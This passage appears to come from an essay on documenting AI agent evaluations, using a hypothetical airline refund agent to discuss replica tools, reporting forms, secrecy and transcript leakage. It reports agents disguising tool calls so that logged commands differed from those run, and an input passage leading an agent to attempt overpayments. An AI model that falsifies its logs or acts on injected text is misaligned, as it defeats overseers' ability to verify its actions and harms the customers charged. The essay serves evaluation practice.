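| The result lapses if | The payment company changes `refund`, the retriever falls below 92% overall or on refund queries, or the airline changes the agent or the harness. It lapses on 30 September in any case. |

The comparison with live tools limits what the airline can conclude from the agent's 90% success rate on the replica. If "pending" appears in 4% of live conversations and nothing else differs, the live success rate lies between 86.4% and 90.4%, depending on how often the agent handles that reply correctly. Because the 4% comes from only two cases in 50, the true share could plausibly be as high as about 14%, which would put the lower end near 77%. The airline could add "pending" to the replica and test the agent on it before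 launch.

A simpler test needs a shorter statement. If all four tools had been stubs, the airline could write: "Every tool returned 'success' to any well-formed call. The result shows only that the agent made acceptable calls in an acceptable order."

### Objections to fuller reporting

Evaluators have some reason to be wary of another form. Reuel and colleagues point out that filling in new forms by hand repeats work already done for other documents, and that few people have adopted such forms. Their own cards take information automatically from existing sources and are useful even when incomplete. Gertler and colleagues likewise recommend generating the description from the system's configuration, because a separate document soon goes out of date.

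Software could fill in the versions, hashes, limits and excluded runs in the airline's statement. Someone would still have to write the assumptions, the description of the attacker and the conditions under which the result lapses, which would take perhaps an hour. Collecting the evidence takes far more work, especially grading 2,500 searches. But the airline needs most of that evidence to rely on the result, even if it publishes nothing.

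Commercial secrecy is a better reason to withhold files than to withhold the statement. A vendor may regard the design of its harness as proprietary, and Gertler and colleagues accept that its code and prompts can stay private. They suggest publishing hashes of the files and letting authorised reviewers inspect the files themselves. A hash only shows that a file hasn't changed, so this works only if a reviewer gets access.

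The airline also has good reason not to publish the passage that made its agent attempt overpayments, but a competitor would probably gain little from learning that `refund` was a replica. Gertler and colleagues expect disclosure to spread mainly if leaderboards or large buyers require it.

Publishing transcripts carries a different risk. They can reveal the tasks and answers to future models, so the network recommends keeping benchmark questions or answers private. But Princeton University considers transcripts a prerequisite for meaningful safety evaluation. Its researchers used them to find that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench across all models, which the accuracy scores didn't show.

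As a compromise, Masters and colleagues suggest that researchers can redact a record or restrict access to it as long as they state what they left out and why. The airline could publish its statement in full and show the transcripts only to reviewers. Most of the statement would not help an agent cheat. For example, knowing that the database resets before each conversation doesn't reveal the right refund. The location of the goal records would help, so it should stay out of the statement.

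A completed form can also be wrong. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access while their machines were online, and it would presumably have written the same thing on a form. The researchers who gave generous passes on the checklist were looking for flaws in other people's benchmarks, so evaluators who describe their own tests may well be more lenient. The airline's statement therefore has an evidence column, where each entry names a check that could have failed, such as looking in the test ledger for a payment before each "success".

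Even a log is weak evidence if the agent can influence it. Gertler and colleagues cite an investigation of the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, which found that agents had disguised some tool calls so that the recorded commands differed from those they ran. About 7% of the transcripts investigated contained such disguises, all on a small scale. The airline's evidence for `refund` therefore comes from a ledger that the agent can't edit, and someone should compare that ledger with the harness's record.

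If nobody has checked an assumption, the entry should read "not checked". The airline would have to write that in the entry for its simulated customer, because nobody compared the simulated customer's messages with those of real passengers.
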